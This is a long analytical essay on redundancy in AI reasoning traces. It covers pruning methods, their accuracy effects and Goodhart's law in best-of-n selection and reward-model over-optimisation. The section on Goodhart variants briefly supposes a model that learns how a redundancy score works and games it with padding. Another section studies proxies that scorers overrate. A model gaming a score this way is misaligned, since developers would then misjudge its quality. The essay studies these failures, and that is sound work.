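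Repetition can be useful in training data even when it corrects nothing. Kang and colleagues took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six versions of each, cut after the first, second and so on up to the sixth appearance. They trained two small models on each version, using the same number of tokens each time. With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on the longest version gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest, even though it covered only about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace that returns to a problem several times shows the model several ways of solving it. A team that filtered its training data for redundancy would probably have kept the shortest version.

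By contrast, adding more examples of successful correction to the training data made no difference. The trained models followed a wrong answer with a right one only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time, whether none or all of the training traces contained such a correction.

### What repetition does for a reader

Step 6 is there for the reader, so rates of correction have no bearing on it. Research on school texts and legal documents is more relevant because it has examined how editing a text to improve its score affects a reader's understanding.

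The scores in that research are readability formulas, which estimate a text's difficulty mainly from the length of its sentences and the difficulty of its words. Davison and Kantor (1982), in *On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts*, compared four texts written mainly for adults with versions adapted for less skilled readers. Some changes, such as splitting complex sentences, may have been attempts to reach a level set by a formula. These changes did not always succeed, and some made the text harder to understand. The adaptations worked best when the adaptor wrote conscientiously instead of fitting the text to a formula. Davison and Kantor based these conclusions on an analysis of the changes themselves, and called for experiments to find out what makes a text readable.

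Anderson and Davison (1986) review experiments on several such changes in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*. Splitting a sentence often removes a connective such as "because", so the reader has to guess how the two halves relate. If someone moved a switch and the lights went off, moving the switch may have turned them off, or the person may have moved it to turn them back on. Irwin found that both fifth-graders and college students understood reversible relationships like this better when the text included the connective, although it made the sentences longer.

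Restating and explaining can help too. Beck and colleagues rewrote two stories from school readers to clear up vague pronouns, explain unfamiliar ideas and clarify the connections between events. The revised stories scored a full grade level harder on a standard readability formula, but both skilled and less skilled third-graders remembered the central events better. Charrow and Charrow tested two ways of rewriting jury instructions on adults. Simplifying the words and shortening the sentences improved the readability score, but people recalled no more and sometimes less. People recalled and paraphrased the instructions significantly better when the sentences were reorganised around the important information, although this hardly changed the score.

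Readability formulas had some value. In one study, text features explained 80% to 85% of the variation in students' responses across texts of widely varying difficulty. When other researchers repeated the study with seventh-graders and texts suited to them, the figure was only 20% to 40%. A measure that can separate a first-grade primer from a physics textbook may not help much in choosing between two versions of the same paragraph. Redish and Selzer, in *Place of Readability Formulas in Technical Communication*, therefore recommend testing documents on the people who will use them.

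Reasoning traces contain many of the same kinds of wording. Step 3 of the clinic trace could read, "The discount covers the whole order, so it is 10% of $108, or $10.80." That restates a premise and adds a connective, but it gives the same result as "The discount is $10.80." A redundancy score might well favour the shorter version, although the clinic can see from the longer one where the figure came from and which assumption to question.

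Beck and colleagues chose their additions to fill particular gaps in a reader's understanding, so their work does not justify the repetition that models actually produce. Much of a long trace repeats results the reader has already seen, and participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study found DeepSeek-R1's long traces the hardest to follow.

### When repetition is worth keeping

A check is most valuable when it is independent of the mistake it is meant to catch, and models often have trouble checking their own work independently. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models respond to the same error in their own output and in text from an outside source. They corrected the error much less often when it was in their own output. Even Claude Sonnet 4 had a "blind spot" of 41.4%, where zero would mean that the source of the error made no difference. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction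 Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% across 14 open models, but adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

"Wait" contains no mathematics, so a score for progress would give it no credit, but it can set off a correction that the model would not otherwise have made. Penalising such words, as the Mellum2 recipe does outside maths and reasoning tasks, could therefore remove something useful. The effect may be smaller in newer reasoning models, because *Self-Correction Bench* links the blind spot to a lack of error correction in the training data, and these models already write "Wait" often. A check by a different method, a calculator or a second model is more independent than going over the same lines again, provided it does not start from the same wrong figure.

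Checks also help more when the problem is hard. The table shows the ten-step calculation with different error rates, on the same assumption that a check repairs 80% of errors and raises no false alarms.

| Chance of error at each step | Right answers without checks | Right answers with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 60% | 90% |
| 20% | 11% | 66% |

The last row is probably too optimistic, since a model that often gets a step wrong may be equally bad at checking it. Results from real models point in the same direction as the table, but the effects are much smaller. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered its accuracy by 5.8 points on the difficult AIME 2025 competition problems and by 3.0 points on the easier MATH500, though the smaller drop still more than doubled the share of wrong answers, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Models do not seem to check most where it would help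 most. Kang and colleagues found that they rechecked their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones, so a developer could probably remove many checks from easy problems with little loss of accuracy and might do better to encourage them on hard ones.

How much repetition helps a reader depends on how much they already know. McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, tested this with four versions of a science text that differed in how clearly they connected neighbouring sentences and how clearly they connected the text as a whole. According to a student's summary of the study (Felicelli, 2011), 56 students took part and the text was about heart disease. To make the text more coherent, the researchers replaced pronouns with nouns, added connectives and linked unfamiliar ideas to familiar ones. Students who knew little about the subject did better with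 the coherent text on questions that required inference or problem-solving. Students who knew more did better on these questions with the least coherent text, which the researchers attributed to having to work out the missing connections themselves.

That benefit may not carry over to someone reading a trace. The students were trying to learn about the heart, whereas a person approving a bill only needs to know whether it is right, and a gap in the working mostly just slows them down. More explanation isn't always better for beginners either. In an earlier experiment, the researchers tested versions of a biology text with 590, 821 and 1,167 words on 36 students. They found that more explanatory text helped overall, but Felicelli notes that the longest version sometimes led to worse comprehension than the middle one, possibly because its length was hard on weaker readers. McNamara's later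 study of fourth-grade readers also suggests that adding connectives without any explanation is unlikely to be enough for young children reading a challenging text.

In the clinic's case, a manager who negotiated the discount would gain nothing from step 6, but a new bookkeeper who has never seen the supplier's terms would need it.

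## How pruning and gating remove steps, and what happens to accuracy

A developer can prune the traces that a model will learn from, or prune a trace while the model is still writing it. Researchers usually judge pruning by whether the model still answers correctly. On maths problems it generally does, and several teams report higher accuracy. These improvements are less certain than the averages suggest, because a handful of questions account for much of the largest gains.

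### Prune-on-Logic

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, tested whether small models learn better from long traces once the less useful steps are gone. Their method, Prune-on-Logic, has five stages:

1. A large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits each trace into logic steps, which calculate or conclude something, and connectives, such as "Now I need to check".
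2. The same model builds a dependency graph. For each logic step, it picks the smallest set of earlier units that justify the step, then reviews its own choices.
3. The small model, before any training on the traces, scores the eligible steps. These are the steps with exactly one predecessor and one successor in the graph. The score is the rise in perplexity, a measure of how surprised the model is by a text, when the step is missing.
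4. A program deletes the lowest-scoring steps and leaves the rest in their original order.
5. The researchers fine-tune the small model on the shortened traces.

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Suppose the small model's perplexity on the clinic trace is 1.2 around step 3, which works out the discount. If deleting step 3 raises this to 1.3, the step scores 0.1 and is a good candidate for deletion. If perplexity rises to 3.0, the step scores 1.8 and probably stays. The score measures how much harder the text is to predict without the step, so a check that confirms earlier steps will often score low, even if such checks catch many errors elsewhere.

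Zhao and colleagues pruned verification steps, reasoning steps or the whole trace. They trained one version each of Qwen-7B and Llama-8B that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 and could already write long traces. The table gives average accuracy on five tests and the change in how many tokens the models wrote.

| Removed from the training traces | Qwen-7B accuracy | Qwen-7B tokens | Llama-8B accuracy | Llama-8B tokens |
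|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.0% | – | 57.7% | – |
| All verification | 63.0% | −9.5% | 62.9% | −5.7% |
| All reasoning steps | 41.5% | −82.1% | 38.1% | −63.1% |
| All steps | 18.1% | −89.4% | 10.4% | −89.6% |

Removing the reasoning steps lowered accuracy most on hard problems. Qwen-7B's score fell from 88.6% to 81.4% on grade-school maths, and from 33.3% to 3.3% on the AIME competition. Zhao and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from leaner traces, not simply shorter ones.

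### How much of the gain is real?

One of the five tests, AMC23, appears to have only about 40 questions, because its scores move in steps of 2.5 points. Removing verification raised Qwen-7B's score on it from 60.0% to 72.5%, or five more correct answers, and Llama-8B's from 65.0% to 80.0%, or six more. Because each test counts equally, AMC23 accounts for 2.5 points of Qwen's 6.0-point average gain and 3.0 points of Llama's 5.2-point gain. Without AMC23, the average gains would be about 4.3 and 2.8 points.

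AMC23 scores also varied widely between similar settings. When Zhao and colleagues pruned Llama's verification steps at a ratio of 0.9, the model scored 37.5% on AMC23, compared with 80.0% when they removed all of those steps. The larger MATH500 test gives steadier evidence, and on it Qwen gained 3.2 points and Llama gained 3.0.

Removing every step labelled as verification worked better than using the perplexity score to select which ones to remove. The best results therefore provide little evidence about the score, which matters only when some verification steps are kept. In those settings, Llama averaged 53.6% to 57.1%, always below its unpruned 57.7%, and Qwen averaged 57.3% to 59.0%, at most 2.0 points above its unpruned result.

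That rule depends on the labels, and a passage can be both a check and part of the solution. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a room is 19 feet long and 11 feet wide, and the model has to find the ratio of its length to its perimeter. Pruning cuts the trace from 503 tokens to 181. The deleted text includes a passage where the model looks for a common factor of 19 and 60, finds none and concludes that 19:60 is in its simplest form. Deleting it doesn't change the answer here, but for a room measuring 20 feet by 10, the same step would have reduced 20:60 to 1:3.

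Deleting only the connectives from the verification passages lowered average accuracy to 30.4% for Qwen and 31.8% for Llama. Qwen still solved 77.2% of the MATH500 problems and 28.3% of the very difficult AIME problems, but its AMC23 score fell to 2.5%, or one question in 40. A loss of reasoning ability would not easily explain this, because AIME is harder than AMC23. A problem with how Qwen formatted its answers, or how the test extracted them, seems more likely.

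### Does it matter which steps go?

In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that pruning methods that targeted reflective or self-correcting steps did no better than methods that did not, even though these steps made up about 30% of their long traces. If verification steps confuse small models, targeting them should work better. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pruned traces and checked their main results on Qwen2.5 models. Their student models were ordinary chat models, whereas Zhao and colleagues' could already write long traces, so both findings may hold.

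Lyu and colleagues also compared three ways of scoring whole steps. All three gave similar accuracy, which they attribute to the scores selecting a shared "backbone" of important steps. Their overlap figures, which divide the number of steps that two methods both kept by the number that at least one kept, support this only weakly. With a target of deleting half the trace, LLMLingua2, a model trained to recognise important text, overlapped with the other two scores by 0.36 and 0.38. Two random selections of half the steps would overlap by about 0.33. With a target of deleting 30%, the figures were 0.53 and 0.54, and chance gives 0.54. The other two scores overlapped much more with each other, but both are based on how predictable the text is.

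If very different selections of steps produce similar accuracy, the more likely explanation is that many steps in a long trace are interchangeable. Lyu and colleagues also argue this, noting that long traces repeat and rephrase the essential reasoning throughout. If so, a moderate cut is fairly safe whichever copies it removes.

How much can be pruned safely depends on the task. Accuracy fell earlier and more sharply on maths than on general questions, because a wrong intermediate figure makes every later step wrong. Deleting individual tokens was riskier than deleting steps, since pruning by two of the scores often removed numbers and operators. When the researchers protected those tokens from deletion, most of the difference between these scores and LLMLingua2 disappeared.

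Training on shorter traces did not reliably make the models write less, either. Lyu and colleagues found that student models trained on compressed long traces remained verbose. Similarly, in Prune-on-Logic, removing all verification shortened the example trace by 64% but the models' own output by less than 10%.

### Other ways of removing steps

*Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) also turns each trace into a graph, but uses its shape to decide which checks to delete. A language model labels each step as "progress" or "review". The program deletes a review step if fewer than two later steps follow from it, directly or indirectly, or if it comes in the last tenth of the graph's depth.

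In the clinic trace, no later step builds on the check in step 5, so the program would delete it if the language model labelled it as review. The program would probably keep a check that found the wrong discount, because the corrected discount and total would both follow from it. This is better than deleting every check, but the program still decides whether to keep a check based on what the check led to.

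Pruning reduced the average training trace from 6,468 tokens to 4,439. Yuan and colleagues first trained models on the pruned traces. They then trained them on pairs of correct solutions, with the less redundant one marked as preferred, and finally used reinforcement learning with a length penalty. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 59.72% to 60.95%, and its traces became 42.7% shorter. A smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.68% to 49.91%, although its score on AIME 2024 fell from 30.83% to 26.67%. These results are steadier than those from Prune-on-Logic because they average ten attempts at each problem. But they combine three kinds of training, so they do not show how much pruning alone contributed.

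In another test, which isolates the effect of pruning, Yuan and colleagues gave the original 7-billion-parameter model 1,000 training problems along with a full or pruned trace, and had it answer each one eight times. It was right 98.95% of the time with the full traces and 93.70% with the pruned ones, so the share of wrong answers rose from about 1% to 6%. They take the result as evidence that pruning preserves the core reasoning, since traces truncated to the same length gave only 73.60%. The drop from full to pruned traces is also evidence that the deleted steps contained something the model needed. Mislabelling may be part of the cause. In a sample of 100 steps checked by people, the language model correctly labelled only 85% of the progress steps, so the others could be deleted as reviews.

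*ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds short traces from several longer ones. It starts with 16 solutions to each problem and merges steps that appear to mean the same thing, so the opening of one solution can continue into the ending of another. It merges steps only if doing so does not make the model noticeably less certain about the text. It then trains the model to prefer a short correct solution to a rejected one.

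This last stage works as a gate, and its rules favour brevity more than they seem to. Rejected solutions can be correct or incorrect, but they must have more steps and more tokens than the preferred solution. The model is therefore never shown a wrong solution shorter than the preferred one as an example to avoid. Length alone is enough to tell each preferred solution from its rejected partner, so the model could learn to be brief without learning anything about redundancy.

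Even so, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 58.3% on AIME 2024 and from 92.4% to 93.0% on MATH500, averaged over 16 runs. Token use fell by 28.1% on average. Choosing the shortest available solution as the preferred example, instead of the tenth-shortest, did not reduce accuracy on any of four maths tests.

The training procedure can also cause accuracy losses that look like the effect of shorter traces. When Pan and colleagues reproduced a rival method that prefers the correct solution with the fewest tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.3%. Adding a term to the training objective that directly increases the probability of the preferred solution raised accuracy to 55.8%, with slightly fewer tokens.

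### Pruning while the model writes

*Think Clearly* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) removes parts of a model's memory during generation, without changing the model's training. The model keeps the results of processing earlier tokens in a cache for later use. At regular intervals, usually every 200 tokens, a program inserts a message telling the model that time is up and that it should summarise. The program then measures how strongly the end-of-reasoning marker draws on each earlier token. It removes the least-used tokens from the cache, starting with the steps that have the lowest averages, then deletes the message and lets the model continue. The written trace stays intact, so a reader can still see text that the model can no longer use.

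Average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 63.4% for Qwen-7B and from 52.6% to 55.9% for Llama-8B. Choi and colleagues attribute these gains to removing distractions. But over 90% of Qwen's gain came from three competition tests with about 100 questions in total, on which it got roughly ten more answers right. On MATH500, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 87.0% to 87.2%. Each figure apparently comes from a single run with a fixed random seed.

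A comparison with random eviction adds to the doubt. Deleting tokens at random made no difference on AIME 2024 but raised Qwen's AIME 2025 score from 23.3% to 33.3%, most of the way to the 36.7% that Choi and colleagues' method achieved. Either deleting part of the trace helps regardless of which tokens are removed, or a gain of three questions on a 30-question test can easily happen by chance.

The gains also came with very little pruning, as Qwen's average cache shrank by about 3%. When Choi and colleagues limited a smaller model's cache, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 42.6% to 40.2% at half the usual size and to 36.0% at a quarter.

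A more drastic approach discards all the working and keeps only its conclusions. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) tests this on Llama-Nemotron-8B and reports an average relative loss in accuracy of 8.76%. If the summary of a block of reasoning misses or misstates its conclusion, the model cannot recover that conclusion once the block is discarded. A badly placed boundary between blocks can also cause this by leaving the summary incomplete.

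### Who judges the result?

The table compares the four main methods on the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The starting accuracies differ because the teams used different tests and settings, and because Zhao and colleagues' unpruned model had extra training on full traces. The ChainPrune accuracies are simple averages of its five test scores.

| Method | What it removes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Saving |
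|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune-on-Logic | All verification steps in training traces | 57.0% | 63.0% | 9.5% of tokens |
| Graph-based pruning | Late or unproductive reviews in training traces | 59.7% | 61.0% | 42.7% of tokens |
| ChainPrune | Steps that repeat across sampled solutions | 62.2% | 64.0% | 28% of tokens |
| Think Clearly | Little-used tokens in the model's memory | 57.9% | 63.4% | 3% of cache |

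All four teams check final answers against a key. This check is independent of their pruning rules, but it doesn't test whether a reader could still follow the trace or find a mistake in it. Zhao and colleagues report only accuracy and token counts. Yuan and colleagues also report that their trained model wrote "wait", "hmm" and "check" less often, but this mostly confirms that the training had its intended effect.

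Pan and colleagues examine the traces themselves, using three language models to classify each step as valid, faulty, redundant or an invalid reflection. People settle cases of strong disagreement. Redundant steps fell by 65.9% and faulty steps by 57.8%.

The redundancy result is partly circular. The judges' instructions define a redundant step as one that repeats earlier reasoning, adds nothing useful or elaborates unnecessarily, which is almost exactly what ChainPrune is designed to remove. Both the judges and ChainPrune could therefore classify a useful check as redundant. The judges also have no category for a missing step, so removing a step can only improve a trace's score.

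The count of faulty steps is a more independent test, but the faulty and redundant counts are both totals, and the average trace shrank from 146 steps to 72. If the number of steps the judges saw fell in proportion, the rate of faulty steps dropped by only about 15%, and the rate of redundant steps by about 31%.

### Two checks that cover for each other

Removing several steps together may do harm even if removing any one of them would not. This limits what Zhai and colleagues' deletion test can show, and pruning can therefore go wrong even when the score for every single step is accurate. As a derived example rather than an experimental finding, suppose the clinic trace has a second check, which divides the total by 0.9 to recover the full price ($97.20 ÷ 0.9 = $108). Either check would expose the mistaken discount of $10.08.

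In the earlier example of 1,000 orders, the model got the first total wrong in 50. Suppose that either check alone would lead it to correct the same 40. Then 10 bills are wrong whether the model keeps both checks or only one, so a score that tests one deletion at a time gives each check a value of zero. A pruner that relies on those scores can delete both checks, leaving 50 wrong bills.

This can happen even when the checks overlap only partly. If each independently catches 80% of the errors, only 2 bills are wrong when the model makes both checks. Deleting either check alone adds 8 wrong bills, so the separate scores add up to 16. Deleting both actually adds 48, three times as many.

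Scoring the trace again after every deletion would avoid the problem. In the first case, the remaining check would go from preventing no wrong bills to preventing 40, and the pruner would keep it. But rescoring takes more computation. Removing 10 steps one by one from a 60-step trace takes 555 scores, compared with 60 if the developer scores every step once. Prune-on-Logic computes its scores on the intact trace and then deletes the lowest-scoring steps together. It measures perplexity instead of wrong answers, but the same problem can arise when two steps contain the same information and either one makes the following text easy to predict.

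### A gate that favours short traces

A gate that requires every step to pass is more likely to wrongly reject longer traces, as with ReasonEval's minimum scores, so it can favour short traces without measuring length. If it wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps at random, a faultless trace of 8 steps passes 78% of the time (0.97^8) and one of 20 steps passes 54% of the time (0.97^20). These percentages are again calculated rather than measured.

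If half of a team's traces were short before filtering, 59% of the accepted traces would be short. The team could then train a model on the accepted traces and filter its output in the same way. If the model reproduced the mixture it was trained on, the share of short traces would reach about 67% after the second round and 75% after the third, even though nobody had asked for shorter traces.

The effect shrinks quickly as the gate improves. A gate that wrongly rejects about 1.2% of sound steps would pass 20-step traces 78% of the time.

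For the clinic order, a correct trace that stops at step 4 has an 89% chance of passing. Adding the check and the caveat lowers this to 83%, although both are correct.

A gate that reliably detects faulty steps also rejects every trace in which a check corrected a mistake, because the mistake still counts as a faulty step. The accepted traces contain only checks that found nothing, so checking looks useless to anyone who examines the training data. The effect on the trained model may be small, since Kang and colleagues found that adding examples of successful correction to the training data made no difference.

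## Why choosing by an imperfect score goes wrong

One way to use a score is to sample several traces for the same problem and keep the one that scores highest. This is called best-of-n sampling, and it is the simplest setting in which to study an imperfect score because the model stays the same. The developer can increase the pressure on the score just by raising n. A scoring error has many more chances to decide which trace is kept when there are 1,000 traces than when there are 4.

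### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal when the proxy is optimised. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four, and each has a counterpart in reasoning traces.

In the regressional variant, the score tracks quality imperfectly, so the highest score reflects both quality and luck. A scorer might rate two equally sound versions of the clinic's discount step at 0.93 and 0.97 because of their wording, in which case a developer who picks the higher score is choosing between them on wording alone.

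The extremal variant arises when a relationship that holds for ordinary traces fails for extreme ones. A model's shorter solutions may usually be tidier than its longer ones, but the shortest of 1,000 may be short because it skips the discount. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal one is harder to anticipate.

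In the causal variant, the score correlates with correctness, but selecting on the score does not improve correctness. Suppose short traces are right more often because easy problems need fewer steps. Choosing the shortest of 16 traces for one problem does not make that problem easier.

In the adversarial variant, someone or something games the score. A model that had learned how a redundancy score works could attach a needless remark to a calculation so that the scorer counts the two as one productive step. In plain best-of-n sampling, the model doesn't adapt to the score, so this variant matters mainly when developers train the model on the score.

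### How much of a high score is quality

A simple calculation illustrates the regressional variant. Suppose that a trace's score is its quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. Quality and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of that on average, and the chosen trace has an expected quality of 1.25.

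| Traces sampled | Expected score of the chosen trace | Its expected quality | Expected quality with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

A developer who assumes the score is accurate will expect twice the improvement that selection delivers. Quality still rises all the way down the table, because this kind of error shrinks the gain but never reverses it.

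Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule that, for normal distributions, the share of a high score that comes from quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. If the error's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, that share would be a fifth. The highest-scoring of 16 traces would then have an expected score of 3.95 but an expected quality of only 0.79. The noisier scorer would therefore select a worse trace, on average, while giving it a higher score.

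In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) calculate how many extra samples would make up for the loss. They show that with normal distributions, choosing by an imperfect score achieves a fraction ρ of the gain from choosing by a perfect one, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality (0.71 in the example). Their formula for very large samples, N^(1/ρ²), implies that the developer would need 256 traces to match a perfect choice among 16. The exact calculation gives just under 100, and their simulations showed that the formula overstates the number needed at practical sample sizes.

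### How more choice can make things worse

Well-behaved noise alone cannot make quality fall as n rises. One possible cause is that very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error, and finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the error is normally distributed. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

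A scorer could produce such errors if it fails on traces unlike those it was trained on. Suppose that 1 trace in 100 replaces the difficult part of the argument with "it clearly follows that". These traces have a quality of −2, but the scorer was trained on so few of them that it rates them above all others. The other traces behave as in the table.

When the developer chooses from 4 traces, the expected quality of the choice is 0.62. It rises to 0.77 with 16 traces, because the sample contains a bad trace only 15% of the time. With 100 traces that chance is 63%, and expected quality falls to −0.62. With 1,000, the developer almost always picks a bad trace and quality is −2.

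An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the problem. A random sample of 200 traces would contain about two of the bad ones, so a scorer that judged all the others correctly would still be right 99% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring traces picks out the bad ones because the scorer overrates them.

### When the score leaves out coverage

A score that measures its subject perfectly can also do harm if it omits something valuable that competes for the same tokens. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world in which a person values several attributes, but an agent optimises a proxy that depends on only some of them. A shared limit, like a budget, constrains all the attributes.

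Suppose a trace has 100 tokens to divide between progress towards the answer, which the score measures, and coverage, which it omits. The trace's quality is the sum of the square roots of the two token counts, so each extra token given to either one adds less than the token before it.

| Tokens for progress | Tokens for coverage | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
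| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The score rises throughout, but quality peaks at an even split. Moving the last 10 tokens raises the score by 0.5 and lowers quality by 2.6. This is a smaller version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a content recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being but optimise only the first two. Total value there also rises at first and then falls.

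The paper's first theorem states that if optimisation settles, every attribute the score omits ends up at its minimum. The proof is that if any coverage were left, the optimiser could raise the score by moving a few tokens from coverage to progress, so it would not have settled.

Reaching the minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, as the last row of the table shows. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's total value is guaranteed to fall below any level one cares to name:

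- Total value increases with every attribute, and the proxy increases with every attribute it includes.
- At the limit, more of one attribute requires less of another.
- The optimiser eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.
- Changing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh all the gains.

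Traces satisfy these conditions only in part. Coverage can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited unless the reader badly needs the missing statement. Choosing the best of 16 samples is also much weaker optimisation than maximising the score. And if a model writes 1,000 tokens under a limit of 32,000, it has room for both progress and coverage, so selecting for validity need not displace either. A length penalty changes this because every token adds to the penalty, so progress and coverage have to be traded off against each other. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the direction of the damage than to its size.

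Redundancy scores penalise some kinds of coverage, whereas the theorem assumes only that a score omits them. The clinic trace scores worse with the caveat in step 6 than without it, so a developer who selects by redundancy will prefer the version without the caveat even when tokens are free.

Coverage can be lost even when the score rewards it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates this with meals prepared and customer satisfaction. A score can increase with both and still reach its highest feasible value when satisfaction is completely sacrificed. Similarly, if a 100-token trace is split between progress and coverage, a score that gives 3 points per token of progress and 1 per token of coverage is highest with no coverage.

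### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in reward models, which are trained to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preference labels, optimised responses against the proxies, and then scored the results with the gold model.

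To measure how much optimisation had taken place, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. Choosing among 16 responses gives 1.84, and choosing among 1,000 gives 5.91. They defined *d* as the square root of the KL divergence and found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score, *R*:

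- best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial gain per unit of *d*, and β determines how quickly that rate falls as *d* increases. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β). In the reinforcement learning curve, α is the gain at *d* = 1, and the gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this second curve can't be right very close to zero, where its slope would be infinite. The coefficients differ between the two methods and between proxies.

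They link the two coefficients to different variants of Goodhart's law. Regressional error makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy's own score, while β mostly reflects extremal failures. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which they interpret as greater robustness.

The decline can be gradual. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing among 16 responses gives a gain of 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 responses, then falls to 0.95 at 1,000 and 0.66 at 60,000. Most of the benefit comes from the first few responses, so a developer who stops early loses little.

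Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. But the models belonged to the GPT-3 series, and the scorers judged whole responses to general instructions, not reasoning steps. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. Comparing methods by *d* is also unfair, because reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimisation.

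*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length in the training objective did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. This gives some reason to doubt that a length penalty would protect against a flawed score, but the paper tested summaries of Reddit posts, not reasoning, and judged them by GPT-4's preferences.

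In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how the amount of training data limits useful selection. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and *K* is the KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more selection adds no benefit. For best-of-n sampling, this happens when n is roughly proportional to *M*, though the exact point depends on how well comparisons from one prompt carry over to others.

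They tested the part of the rule that concerns data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain and log *M* explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between them, though it does rule out much faster growth. Raising *M* from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √log *M* by only 40%. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the scorer with 600 had learned from two prompts, and part of the benefit of more data therefore came from its greater variety.

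Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a developer cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and so know when to stop, without a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal. Gao and colleagues' successful forecast suggests that this claim is too strong where an independent standard exists. They had such a standard in their gold model, and measurements at low pressure helped them predict results at higher pressure. The clinic's caveat has no comparable standard unless someone judges whether readers needed it.

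### Tests on reasoning and code

An informal experiment applied best-of-n sampling to reasoning on maths problems. A small model wrote many solutions, and a classifier trained on about 15,000 pairs of right and wrong answers chose among them. As the number of solutions grew, the accuracy of the chosen solutions often rose and then fell. In a second version, the researcher slightly penalised solutions that a stronger judge favoured. Accuracy then fell a lot before the original classifier's scores changed much. That version was designed as a worst case, since ordinary scorers are not built to mark down good reasoning. Both were quick trials from a project that changed direction, so they show that the pattern can occur in reasoning but not how common it is.

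*Proof-Carrying Cognition* has more detailed curves, although they are for short computer programs instead of chains of thought. Running a program gives an objective measure of its quality. In the smaller experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar used a language with six instructions and a learned scorer that used only surface features, such as which instructions were adjacent. They measured quality as the share of eight test cases that a program got right. Choosing by execution raised quality from 0.08 for a single random program to 0.83 for the best of 2,048. When they chose by the learned scorer instead, quality peaked near 512 programs and then fell to 0.10.

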